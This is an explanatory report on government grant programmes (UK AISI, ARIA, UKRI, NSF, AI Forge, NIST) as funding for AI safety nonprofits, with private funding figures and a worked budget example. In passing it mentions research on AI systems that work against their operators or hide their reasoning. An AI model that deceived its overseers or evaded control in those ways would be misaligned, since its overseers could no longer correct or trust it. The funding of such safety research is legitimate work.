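# Government research grants as a revenue source for AI safety nonprofits

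## What is a government research grant, and why do AI safety nonprofits seek one?

A government research grant is money that a public body gives to an outside organisation to do agreed research. The grant comes with written conditions, but the public body receives no product or service in return. AI safety nonprofits seek these grants because most of them depend on donations from a small number of private donors, and governments are one of the few other sources large enough to pay for a research team.

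AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, especially ones more capable than today's. AI companies and universities do some of the research, and independent nonprofits do much of the rest. For example, Redwood Research develops ways to keep an AI system under control even if it works against its operators, and Epoch AI publishes data on the pace of AI progress.

Funders use legal form to decide which organisations count as nonprofits. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body named the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI defines a nonprofit as a registered body that works for the public benefit. A registered UK charity would qualify, and so would a US organisation with 501(c)(3) status, the tax code's category for charities.

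These organisations spend most of their money on staff. They also pay for computing power ("compute"), equipment and offices. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an online post last updated in January 2025, used tax returns to compare total spending with wages at two nonprofits. Total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long known for theoretical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood, which runs experiments on AI models. The post's rule of thumb is that an employee costs about twice their gross salary. That rule is based on only two organisations, and the gap between them suggests that the cost per employee depends heavily on the kind of research. Costs are probably rising too, since Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, encourages its grantees to ask for more compute and higher salaries (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI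 and Biosecurity*, 2026).

### Grants, gifts, contracts and cooperative agreements

Suppose a nonprofit wants to study how to detect an AI model that hides its reasoning. An outside funder could pay for that work in four ways.

A nonprofit can spend an unrestricted gift however it chooses, even if that means dropping a planned study and paying rent instead. A contract is the opposite extreme, in which the government buys something it has specified, such as a working detection tool by a fixed date, and the nonprofit is the supplier.

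A grant lies between a gift and a contract. The funder supports the study because the results should benefit the public, and the nonprofit has to do the study it described. UK AISI told applicants to the Alignment Project that grant funding is "typically distinct from both an unrestricted gift and a contract". A funding agreement sets out the milestones, reports, deliverables and payment schedule, and applicants can rarely negotiate its terms. If the nonprofit cannot finish the project, a formal review follows, and the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. The nonprofit owns any intellectual property it creates but must give the Alignment Project a free licence to use it. It gives up no equity, whereas a company that applies to the same programme may receive an investment in exchange for shares.

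A cooperative agreement is a US award like a grant, except that the agency takes a substantial part in the work. Its scientists might help design the experiments or run some of them. The distinction can be blurry in practice. For example, UK AISI calls the Alignment Project's awards grants, but each shortlisted applicant gets a "Research Sponsor" from UK AISI, who helps refine the proposal and typically holds monthly calls once the work has begun.

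Private foundations also use the word "grant", and some of their grants are close to unrestricted gifts. For example, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years for general support. Nonprofits prefer this kind of funding in large part because it can cover whatever they need.

Government funders want to know what each pound or dollar paid for, and they sort spending into two kinds. Direct costs are those the nonprofit can assign to one project, such as researchers' pay, computing and travel. Indirect costs, or overhead, are shared across projects, such as rent, accounting, legal advice and email. Most AI safety nonprofits have to pay both kinds whether or not a grant covers both.

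Government grants also differ from gifts in timing. Many funders pay in arrears, so the nonprofit spends its own money first, reports the spending and then receives the payment. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears and can make a single advance payment in exceptional cases.

### Who pays for AI safety now

Manifund, a platform where people post projects publicly for donors to fund, keeps a running estimate of private giving to AI safety. The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 version of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The totals are simple sums.

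| Funder | Where its money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
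| Astralis Foundation | A pool of more than a dozen donors | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
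| Four smaller funders | Various | $7 million | $33 million |
| Total | | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the private money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both shares are rough, because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and Manifund describes many of the entries as best guesses. The field is also less varied than the table suggests. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds most of Coefficient's giving and provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Tallinn provided the rest, and both men back Lightcone Commons. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted in its July edition that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

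Even a nonprofit with several funders tends to draw on this same group. The research nonprofit FAR.AI did unusually well in 2025, and its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists five principal supporters, none of them a government agency. They include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Manifund's table counts only private funders, so it doesn't show how much governments give. A 2024 tally accompanying *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the field's total at $111.2 million, including $63.6 million from Coefficient (then named Open Philanthropy) and $10 million, or 9%, from a US National Science Foundation safety programme. Some of that $10 million was private money, because Open Philanthropy had contributed $5 million of the programme's $20 million two-year budget. The tally also omits the UK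 government, so the 9% figure doesn't show how much governments as a whole were spending.

The UK's flagship scheme, the Alignment Project, also mixes public and private sources. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies from several countries. When UK AISI announced the first 60 awards, it put total support for the project at £27 million, or roughly $36 million at the exchange rate in press reports of the launch. Coefficient committed almost ten times that amount in August 2026 alone.

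Estimates of philanthropic funding for AI safety depend heavily on what they count. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (The article disclosed that Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.) The £15 million government programme looked like a major addition by comparison. But Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million, fourteen times as much, because it includes security work and fieldbuilding, which means training and supporting people entering the field. The $12 million figure is also out of date. On the broader definition, the total rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expects it to pass $1 billion in 2026.

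### The case for public money

A government grant makes an AI safety nonprofit less dependent on the few fortunes that supply much of the field's private funding. Those fortunes increasingly depend on the value of AI companies. Reducing that dependence is a better reason to apply than a shortage of money, which is no longer a strong reason now that private giving is on course to triple in a year.

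Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy. He also discussed a projection that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could add around $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was coming to depend on how highly investors valued them.

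Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows what the shares will be worth then.

The older donors may offer less protection than they seem to. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI investments too. He asked a few knowledgeable people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter called the chance "not that low" and cited a 10% estimate from Anthropic's chatbot, though the commenter would have guessed higher. The estimate is too weak to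 plan around, but a 10% risk matters to a nonprofit with three months of reserves.

This has already happened to the field on a smaller scale. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later donations had to return them.

Governments fund research from taxes and borrowing, so their research budgets need not fall when AI shares do. How much this helps is uncertain. Some Anthropic employees apparently believe that an AI slump would take the whole economy down with it, and a government short of revenue may cut research too. Another of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash would matter much, since safety funding is worth less if AI has stalled. That seems too optimistic, because share prices can collapse while the technology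 keeps improving, and nonprofits have to pay their staff either way. Public money also brings political risks, and judging whether it really makes nonprofits less dependent on donors requires evidence about nonprofits more generally.

A second, more practical attraction is that government schemes generally publish a call, a deadline and selection criteria. An organisation that the main donors do not know, or have already turned down, can at least have its proposal considered. Several of the largest private funders do not run open competitions. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research, though it has some open calls. Macroscopic does not answer most proposals, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work.

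A willing private donor, however, is much more convenient. Coefficient recently approved $10 million for a new institute twelve days after the first conversation. No public scheme is likely to match that, so a nonprofit has to weigh private money, which is quick and flexible but may not last, against government money, which takes more work to win and keep.

### An example organisation

We can put numbers on that work using an invented organisation. It has ten staff, spends $2.0 million a year, and is considering a government grant for a one-year research project.

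| | Whole organisation, per year | Proposed project |
|---|---|---|
| Research salaries | $1,100,000 | $440,000 |
| Other direct costs | $400,000 | $160,000 |
| All direct costs | $1,500,000 | $600,000 |
| Indirect costs | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Full cost | $2,000,000 | $800,000 |

The organisation's true overhead is 33% of direct costs ($500,000 divided by $1.5 million) but 25% of total spending, so an overhead rate means little unless its base is stated. The project would take up 40% of the organisation's work, so the table assigns it 40% of the overhead.

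The organisation holds $500,000 in reserves. It spends about $167,000 a month, so the reserves would last three months if all income stopped. The project costs $800,000 in full. If a funder paid only the $600,000 in direct costs, the organisation would have to raise the other $200,000 from its donors.

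## What do the UK and its partner governments offer?

UK AISI has run three grant programmes since 2024, and nonprofits outside the UK could apply to two of them. The largest is the Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 awards in February 2026. UK AISI promised a second round for that summer, but by August it no longer expected to run one in 2026. The government gave the institute another £120 million in the October 2026 budget, but did not clearly set any of it aside for outside researchers.

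| Programme | Opened | Total | Award per project | Which nonprofits could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | Up to £4 million | Up to £200,000 | UK only |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | UK and foreign |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | UK and foreign |

The first total is what 20 grants of the maximum size would cost.

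The invented nonprofit's one-year project costs $800,000 in full, or about £598,000 at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. A grant from either of the first two programmes would cover at most a third of that. Only the Alignment Project makes awards large enough to cover all of it.

### Systemic AI Safety Grants

UK AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024) invited proposals for about 20 exploratory projects of up to 12 months each. Systemic safety deals with what happens when hospitals, banks or power grids start to rely on AI, rather than with flaws in the AI model itself. UK AISI ran the programme with two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the UK's public research funders.

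Only a UK organisation could hold the grant, and each could lead only one bid. Organisations qualified if UKRI already recognised them as eligible for research funding. A non-academic organisation without that recognition could apply if it was eligible for UK government subsidies and could offer a research environment "of international standing". A UK charity could therefore lead a bid, but a US nonprofit would have had to join another organisation's.

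Very few nonprofits won grants. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* names the organisations behind all 20 projects, and universities lead 17 of them. The other three leads are the Alan Turing Institute (a charity that serves as the national institute for data science and AI), the company Newton's Tree, and the research centre of a government regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Mila, a nonprofit AI institute in Montreal, is a partner on one of the Oxford projects. No independent AI safety nonprofit of the kind that depends on Coefficient Giving leads a project.

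This may reflect who applied more than how the reviewers chose. UK AISI received over 300 applications from universities, businesses and nonprofits, but it didn't publish how many came from each. The subject may also have put off some nonprofits. The winning projects include work on AI risk training for union workers, AI agents in telecoms networks, and privacy risks from smart glasses and other wearables, all fairly different from the work of an organisation like Redwood.

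### The Challenge Fund

UK AISI opened its second programme to nonprofits and universities in any country. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the fund had £5 million in total, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size. It focused on security problems, such as people misusing AI for cyber-attacks or getting round a model's safeguards, but UK AISI also welcomed other ideas on safe AI development.

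Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the grant. This condition is harder to meet for a nonprofit with generous donors. If Coefficient would probably fund the same study, the nonprofit needs to explain what the grant would add, such as a larger experiment or access to UK AISI's researchers.

UK AISI gave two different timetables for its decisions. On its *Grants* page, it promised an answer to the initial expression of interest within two to four weeks and a final decision within four weeks of the full application. But *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), its listing on the government's grants website, allowed 12 weeks for each stage, so an applicant could wait more than five months, not counting the time spent on the full application.

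### The Alignment Project

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI asked for work on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Proposals on governance or policy could qualify if they addressed those problems. UK AISI also published a long list of research questions, but warned applicants in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* not to treat the amount of detail on each topic as a sign of its importance. The detail varied largely because UK AISI's teams and collaborators had worked on some topics more than others.

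Researchers at "any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide" could apply, according to UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025). Applicants had to pass checks on their legal registration and finances, and UK AISI would reject any that looked financially unstable. A nonprofit with three months of reserves might therefore have to show where its next year's income would come from, which is easier with committed donors.

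#### Whose money it is

Public bodies, including UKRI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Australia's AI Safety Institute, back the Alignment Project alongside AI companies and philanthropies. The project started with £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the new total, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The announcement does not break down the other £21.4 million, so it's unclear how much of an average award comes from taxpayers.

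This weakens the main argument for public money. A nonprofit that applied in order to depend less on fortunes made in AI could receive a grant that OpenAI paid for. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects win, and that another organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers its contribution. That should reassure most applicants, but it may not satisfy a nonprofit that publishes critical evaluations of OpenAI's models, since readers may care who funded the grant as well as who awarded it.

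The terms also depend on the funder. UK AISI told applicants that each member of the coalition could score proposals by its own criteria, and that members other than UK AISI might use different funding agreements. A nonprofit should ask which member will pay before it agrees to any terms.

Project length also depends on the funder. UK AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. These were not strict limits, but the invented nonprofit's one-year project fits the second range much better. Cutting it to six months would halve the cost to about $400,000 but leave little time to hire anyone, though UK AISI let applicants include recruitment in their timetables or ask for a later start.

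#### Who won

UK AISI chose the 60 projects from more than 800 applications. If those projects shared the whole £27 million, the average award was about £450,000, or roughly $600,000, which happens to match the direct costs of the invented nonprofit's project.

UK AISI described three winning projects to illustrate the range: one led by economists at Yale and MIT, one led by physicists at Stanford, and one from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more Stanford projects. LawZero's award shows that an independent nonprofit can win, but these few publicised examples don't show what share of the 60 awards went to nonprofits.

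LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system it intends to be safe by design. The funded work includes a method for tracking where web data came from and how far to trust it. This should help the model distinguish fact from opinion and make it less likely to imitate undesirable behaviour in the human writing it is trained on.

The other part splits the system into one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can read the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should judge claims without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero hopes that a checker with no goals will have no reason to deceive anyone.

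LawZero is an unusual applicant. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known AI researchers and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and it had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review. Even so, LawZero's success is weak evidence about the chances of a ten-person nonprofit with an unknown founder.

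#### When a nonprofit counts as a business

The UK's Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits the public money that can go to "enterprises", meaning organisations competing in a market. An enterprise can receive up to £315,000 over three financial years as "minimal financial assistance". UK AISI warned Alignment Project applicants that an enterprise that had already received more than this might be ineligible.

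The limit generally doesn't apply to nonprofits, but it can apply to a charity that sells goods or services in a competitive market, because that makes it an enterprise. UK AISI gave the example of a research body that sells AI models. A nonprofit that charges AI companies to test their models could plausibly count as an enterprise too.

If such a nonprofit had received two £200,000 grants in this category during the past three years, its £400,000 total would be £85,000 over the limit, and it might be unable to take an Alignment Project grant of any size. The limit doesn't apply to a nonprofit that gives all its research away. For one that earns fees, it makes sense to confirm with the funder whether the limit applies before writing a proposal.

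#### Researchers without an organisation

The lead applicant needed an employment contract with an eligible organisation throughout the grant. This ruled out most PhD students as lead applicants, though they could be collaborators. It would also have ruled out independent researchers, so UK AISI offered to match them with host organisations case by case.

The host signs the funding agreement, receives the money and passes it on to any collaborators. It also bears the risk if they fail to deliver. Two researchers who have not yet set up a nonprofit can apply through a host without first building a finance department. But the grant belongs to the host. UK AISI told university applicants that it would end the agreement if they moved to another university during the project, and a researcher hosted by a nonprofit would probably face the same difficulty.

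### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, UK AISI announced that applications for the next round would "open this summer". The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave the same timing, and the project's website still listed a summer opening in March.

By August the message had changed. UK AISI wrote on the website for *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run "further academic grant programs".

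UK AISI may have used "academic" loosely to mean "research". If it meant universities only, most of the organisations Manifund works with would lose access to the UK's main AI safety grants.

For the first round of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the listing on the government's grants website defined an academic institution as one that could receive money from its own country's research funding agency. Some independent research organisations would meet that definition. But nonprofits had a separate category in that round, and nobody outside UK AISI can know yet whether new programmes will keep either definition.

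The change of plan could have hurt a nonprofit that relied on the announcement. If the invented organisation had budgeted for a $600,000 award, the shortfall would have been 30% of its annual spending, more than its entire reserves. A nonprofit should leave a promised funding round out of its budget until it has won an award.

### The October 2026 budget

UK AISI's budget has grown, so the government's finances do not obviously explain the missing round. The 2025 Spending Review allocated the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million in the budget of 28 October 2026, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). This addition is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

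Most of the £120 million will probably stay inside government. The Treasury said the money would help UK AISI develop standards against AI risks, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* described it as support for the institute's testing and research. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade body techUK, itemised the AI measures and listed the £120 million as a single sum, with nothing set aside for outside grants.

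UK AISI could still give some of the money away as grants. A tenth of it would fund about 27 more awards of the first round's average size. But it does not appear to have opened a new call by early November 2026, and the budget is weak evidence that one is coming.

The government's £25 million AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund is separate from UK AISI's Challenge Fund, despite the similar name. It belongs to a programme that the government is running with the UK cyber security industry, and it seems to be aimed mainly at companies. A nonprofit that works on AI-enabled hacking may still want to read the rules when they appear.

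The government will also buy £80 million of research and development from British companies. Any nonprofit that won some of that work would have a contract rather than a grant. techUK pointed out that the budget gave no dedicated funding to the government's plan to encourage independent checking of AI systems. This gap affects nonprofits more directly, because several AI safety nonprofits already do such checks.

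### ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a UK government body that funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop AI systems that come with mathematical evidence of their safety. The programme's second technical area, TA2, covers machine learning.

For the second phase of TA2, ARIA wanted one entity to carry out the whole research agenda, a much bigger undertaking than an ordinary project grant. ARIA's *Call for proposals* (2025) required applicants to explain how they would govern the entity as well as what research it would do. ARIA reserved the right to share the general ideas in those answers with rival applicants, because it wanted the best governance structure, whoever proposed it. Applicants could object, and ARIA exempted ideas that gave a particular group its advantage, such as whom it planned to recruit.

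A design like this suits people who want to found a new research organisation, but it offers little to an existing nonprofit that needs money for one study, unless the nonprofit is willing to reorganise around ARIA's agenda.

ARIA also required most applicants to do the majority of the work in the UK, measured by both project costs and staff time. If the invented nonprofit were based in California and applied to ARIA, it would have to spend more than $400,000 of its $800,000 in the UK, and UK staff would have to work more than half of the hours, so hiring one person in London would not be enough. ARIA applied the rule to "the vast majority of applicants", not all of them, but a foreign nonprofit would need a strong reason to expect an exception.

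### UKRI's ordinary research grants

UKRI spends far more on research than UK AISI does, and it funds some AI work through its normal competitions. Universities are eligible by default, but eligibility is an obstacle for nonprofits because most charities must first be recognised as independent research organisations.

Broadly, the charity has to show that it can lead research independently of any university. UKRI has recognised large museums and established research institutes on this basis. The hypothetical nonprofit has only ten staff, some of whom are not researchers, so it shouldn't count on being recognised. It needs this recognition before anyone considers the merits of its proposal.

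Recognition could still be worth pursuing for a larger UK nonprofit, because it would open up competitions that don't depend on UK AISI's changing plans. It might also help with applications to UK AISI itself, since the Alignment Project's definition of an academic institution included any organisation eligible for UK Research Council funding. If the institute restricts its next programmes to academic institutions under the same definition, recognition could make a charity eligible.

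An easier option for a small nonprofit is to join a university's bid as a partner. The university holds the grant and deals with UKRI, and the nonprofit does an agreed part of the work. UK AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants included several such partnerships, such as a King's College London project with two robotics and maritime companies. But the nonprofit gives up control, because the university leads the project and answers to the funder.

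### Canada and Australia

The Canadian AI Safety Institute runs its research programme with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation whose grants go mainly to academics. Both also back the Alignment Project, as does Australia's AI Safety Institute. For a nonprofit without academic staff in Canada, the Alignment Project has therefore been more promising than the CIFAR programme.

The Alignment Project is open to applicants worldwide, but each funder can apply its own criteria, so Canada or Australia could favour researchers at home. If so, a Canadian or Australian nonprofit may have better odds than an American one. Nothing published so far confirms that either government does this. The UK government said the first 60 projects came from eight countries, but didn't say which funder paid for which project.

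## What do US civilian science agencies offer?

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US agency for basic research outside medicine, and American nonprofits can apply to it directly. Its opportunities in AI safety are narrow, though. NSF has archived the safety programme it ran with Open Philanthropy, and AI Forge, a newer programme on similar subjects, recruits only universities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses US CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI. US CAISI's work is closer to AI safety than most of what NSF funds, but it has very little money to pass on.

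### How NSF funds AI research

NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The awards go to about 3,000 universities, nonprofits, companies and other organizations. NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024) forecast over 12,900 awards for fiscal year 2024. This suggests that NSF now makes about a third fewer awards, though the comparison is rough because the earlier number is a forecast and the later one is a rounded annual figure.

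NSF says it invests over $700 million a year in AI, on a page it retitled *Super Intelligence* to follow a September 2026 executive order. That total includes basic AI research, AI tools for other sciences and studies of AI's effects on society, so it is a poor guide to how much NSF spends on safety.

Some of this money goes through standing computer science programmes, which take proposals on broad subjects. A nonprofit can propose a safety study to one of these without waiting for NSF to announce a safety programme, but it competes with proposals from every other area of computer science. NSF also issues solicitations, which are calls for proposals on a particular subject, with their own rules and deadlines. It also funds the National AI Research Institutes, large research centres led by universities, which a ten-person nonprofit could realistically join only as a partner.

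Most NSF awards are grants. With a standard grant, NSF commits a set amount for a set period, with no commitment to fund more. With a continuing grant, it funds an initial period, usually a year, and states that it intends to fund more if the results are good and the money is available. A standard grant would suit the hypothetical nonprofit's one-year project, but the nonprofit would have to submit a new proposal to continue the work.

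NSF doesn't normally pay for classified research or for developing commercial products. A nonprofit building a model-testing service to sell to AI companies would need another funder for the product, although NSF might support the research behind it.

### Which nonprofits can apply

NSF's rules are easier for a small nonprofit to meet than UKRI's. NSF's current proposal guide lists nonprofits outside academia as eligible, alongside universities. It lists companies and foreign organisations separately, under "Organizations That May Be Eligible". Individuals who are not affiliated with an organisation cannot apply.

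NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) requires nonprofit applicants to be in the US and "directly associated with educational or research activities", such as independent research laboratories. The invented nonprofit would probably qualify if it were American, because it spends most of its money on research. A group that mainly campaigns for AI regulation probably wouldn't, and a London charity would normally need an American partner.

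Each solicitation can change these general rules, so a nonprofit should read the solicitation's eligibility section first. NSF has added two supplements to the guide since December 2025, and in July 2026 it presented a plain-language replacement for public comment (NSF, 2026). A proposal must follow the edition in force on the day the nonprofit submits it.

If a solicitation accepts proposals only from universities, a nonprofit may still be able to take part through a subaward. The university includes the nonprofit's work and budget in its own proposal. If the proposal is funded, NSF pays the university, which then pays the nonprofit its share under a separate agreement. It is best to arrange the subaward before the university applies, because adding one later generally requires NSF's permission.

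If a university won a $1.2 million grant and paid the hypothetical nonprofit $300,000 of it to run experiments, that would cover 15% of the nonprofit's annual spending. The university would control the project, as in a UKRI partnership.

Two eligible organisations can also submit linked proposals for the same project. Each then receives its own award from NSF, which gives the nonprofit more independence from the university but makes it directly responsible for following the federal rules.

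### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the programme's $20 million budget, so a nonprofit that won an award would still have received part of its funding from the field's largest private donor.

NSF planned about nine awards a year in two sizes. "Foundation" projects could cost up to $800,000 and last up to three years, and "synergy" projects could cost up to $1.5 million and last up to four. The invented nonprofit's project, with a total cost of $800,000, would just have fit the smaller category. NSF also barred applicants from offering to pay part of the cost, so a nonprofit could not have used donations to make its bid look cheaper.

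NSF wanted to prevent AI systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what many alignment researchers worry about. It also said that safety might require new ways to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic.

But applicants had to define safety precisely for a whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it, so studying a worrying behaviour was not enough. A synergy project also had to include experiments on a working system. NSF excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, which would have ruled out much of the work on people tricking chatbots into ignoring their safeguards.

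These requirements suited engineers who work on robots, vehicles and power grids, and the first awards reflected that. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. Princeton's project monitors robots and self-driving cars and intervenes when they become unsafe, and a project at Virginia Tech and Berkeley stress-tests AI in power systems. Only two of the 11 were clearly about generative AI. Harvard researchers aimed to develop mathematical assurances for systems like ChatGPT, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on the output of AI programs.

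Although independent nonprofits were formally eligible, none of the 11 awards went to one. The only recipient that wasn't a university was the Augusta University Research Institute, which belongs to one. Few nonprofits may have applied, so the result doesn't show that reviewers were biased against them.

The first round was fairly quick by government standards. Proposals were due on 26 May 2023, and by 12 December *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) had reported two awards involving the University of Pennsylvania. A second deadline followed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme.

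### AI Forge

The US government returned to some of the same problems in 2025, this time for reasons of national security. The White House's AI Action Plan called for a programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" (DARPA, 2026). DARPA, the US military's research agency, was to lead the programme, which became AI Forge, with help from NSF and US CAISI.

The goal of interpretability research is to make an AI system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. Control research is the search for tools that keep a system within set limits and provide evidence that they work. Adversarial robustness, which NSF had excluded from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, is the ability to withstand deliberate attacks. The programme's website now lists a fourth area, AI assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

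DARPA and its partners based the research problems partly on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies. They then asked only US universities what they could contribute. The request also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* told each university to send a single response approved by a senior official, such as its vice president for research.

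Universities that want funding first join a research forum. Riverside Research, which handles the solicitations, sends each one to the forum's members, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. In August 2026 the same page listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects. The first funding cycle had closed by then, and GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* said the schedule for the next was still to come.

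It is odd that the programme excludes nonprofits, because some of them work on its subject. Redwood Research specialises in AI control, and other independent groups work on interpretability and robustness. NSF described the programme as a way to link AI companies' advances with university research and the needs of the intelligence community, which leaves no obvious role for nonprofits.

A nonprofit's best chance is probably to approach a university that has already joined. Granted AI's *AI Forge Program*, a listing in a commercial funding directory, describes the awards as one-year projects, which would fit the hypothetical nonprofit's timetable. The two should ask Riverside Research whether the university may pass money to an outside partner before they draft anything together.

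### What else NSF had open in late 2026

Nonprofits that maintain open-source software may also be able to apply under NSF's *Safety, Security, and Privacy of Open-Source Ecosystems (Safe-OSE)* (2024). Preliminary proposals are due each year on the second Tuesday in January, and full proposals on the fourth Tuesday in April. If NSF keeps to that timetable, the next deadlines are 12 January and 27 April 2027.

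NSF chose eight teams in the first round and gave each up to $1.5 million for up to two years. The money is for fixing weaknesses in open-source products and the systems used to build and distribute them. The grants could suit a nonprofit if many laboratories use its free software to test AI models and attackers could tamper with that software. They wouldn't pay for a study of how the models behave.

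Granted AI, a commercial directory, also briefly mentions an NSF programme called X-Labs, which uses "other transactions" instead of grants. These agreements aren't covered by the ordinary grant rules or NSF's proposal guide, so X-Labs could have quite different eligibility rules. NSF's official notice is needed to confirm the details.

The hypothetical nonprofit's most realistic way to lead an NSF project on robustness, interpretability or evaluation is to apply to the standing computer science programmes. NSF does not appear to have a solicitation dedicated to those subjects that accepts nonprofits as lead applicants.

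### NIST and US CAISI

NIST develops measurements and technical standards and does much of its research in its own laboratories. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) set out the agency's budget in June 2026.

| Part of NIST's budget | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes, including US CAISI | $843.9 million | $729.2 million |
| Outside research projects chosen by Congress | $405.3 million | $0 |
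| Outside construction projects chosen by Congress | $257.9 million | $0 |
| Support for manufacturing | $212.0 million | $37.0 million |
| NIST's own buildings | $128.0 million | $87.8 million |
| Total | $1,847.1 million | $854.0 million |

More than a third of the 2026 total was for outside projects chosen by Congress. There is no open competition for this money, so a nonprofit would need a member of Congress to champion its project. The manufacturing money also supports outside organisations, including an institute for biopharmaceutical manufacturing and a planned one for AI in manufacturing, but neither is an obvious fit for AI safety research.

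US CAISI accounts for only $11.0 million of the laboratory money. The invented nonprofit's $800,000 project would take up 7% of that, which also has to cover US CAISI's own staff. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million on expanding its AI work through US CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The $55 million gives NIST more room to pay for outside work, though its own scientists need funding too.

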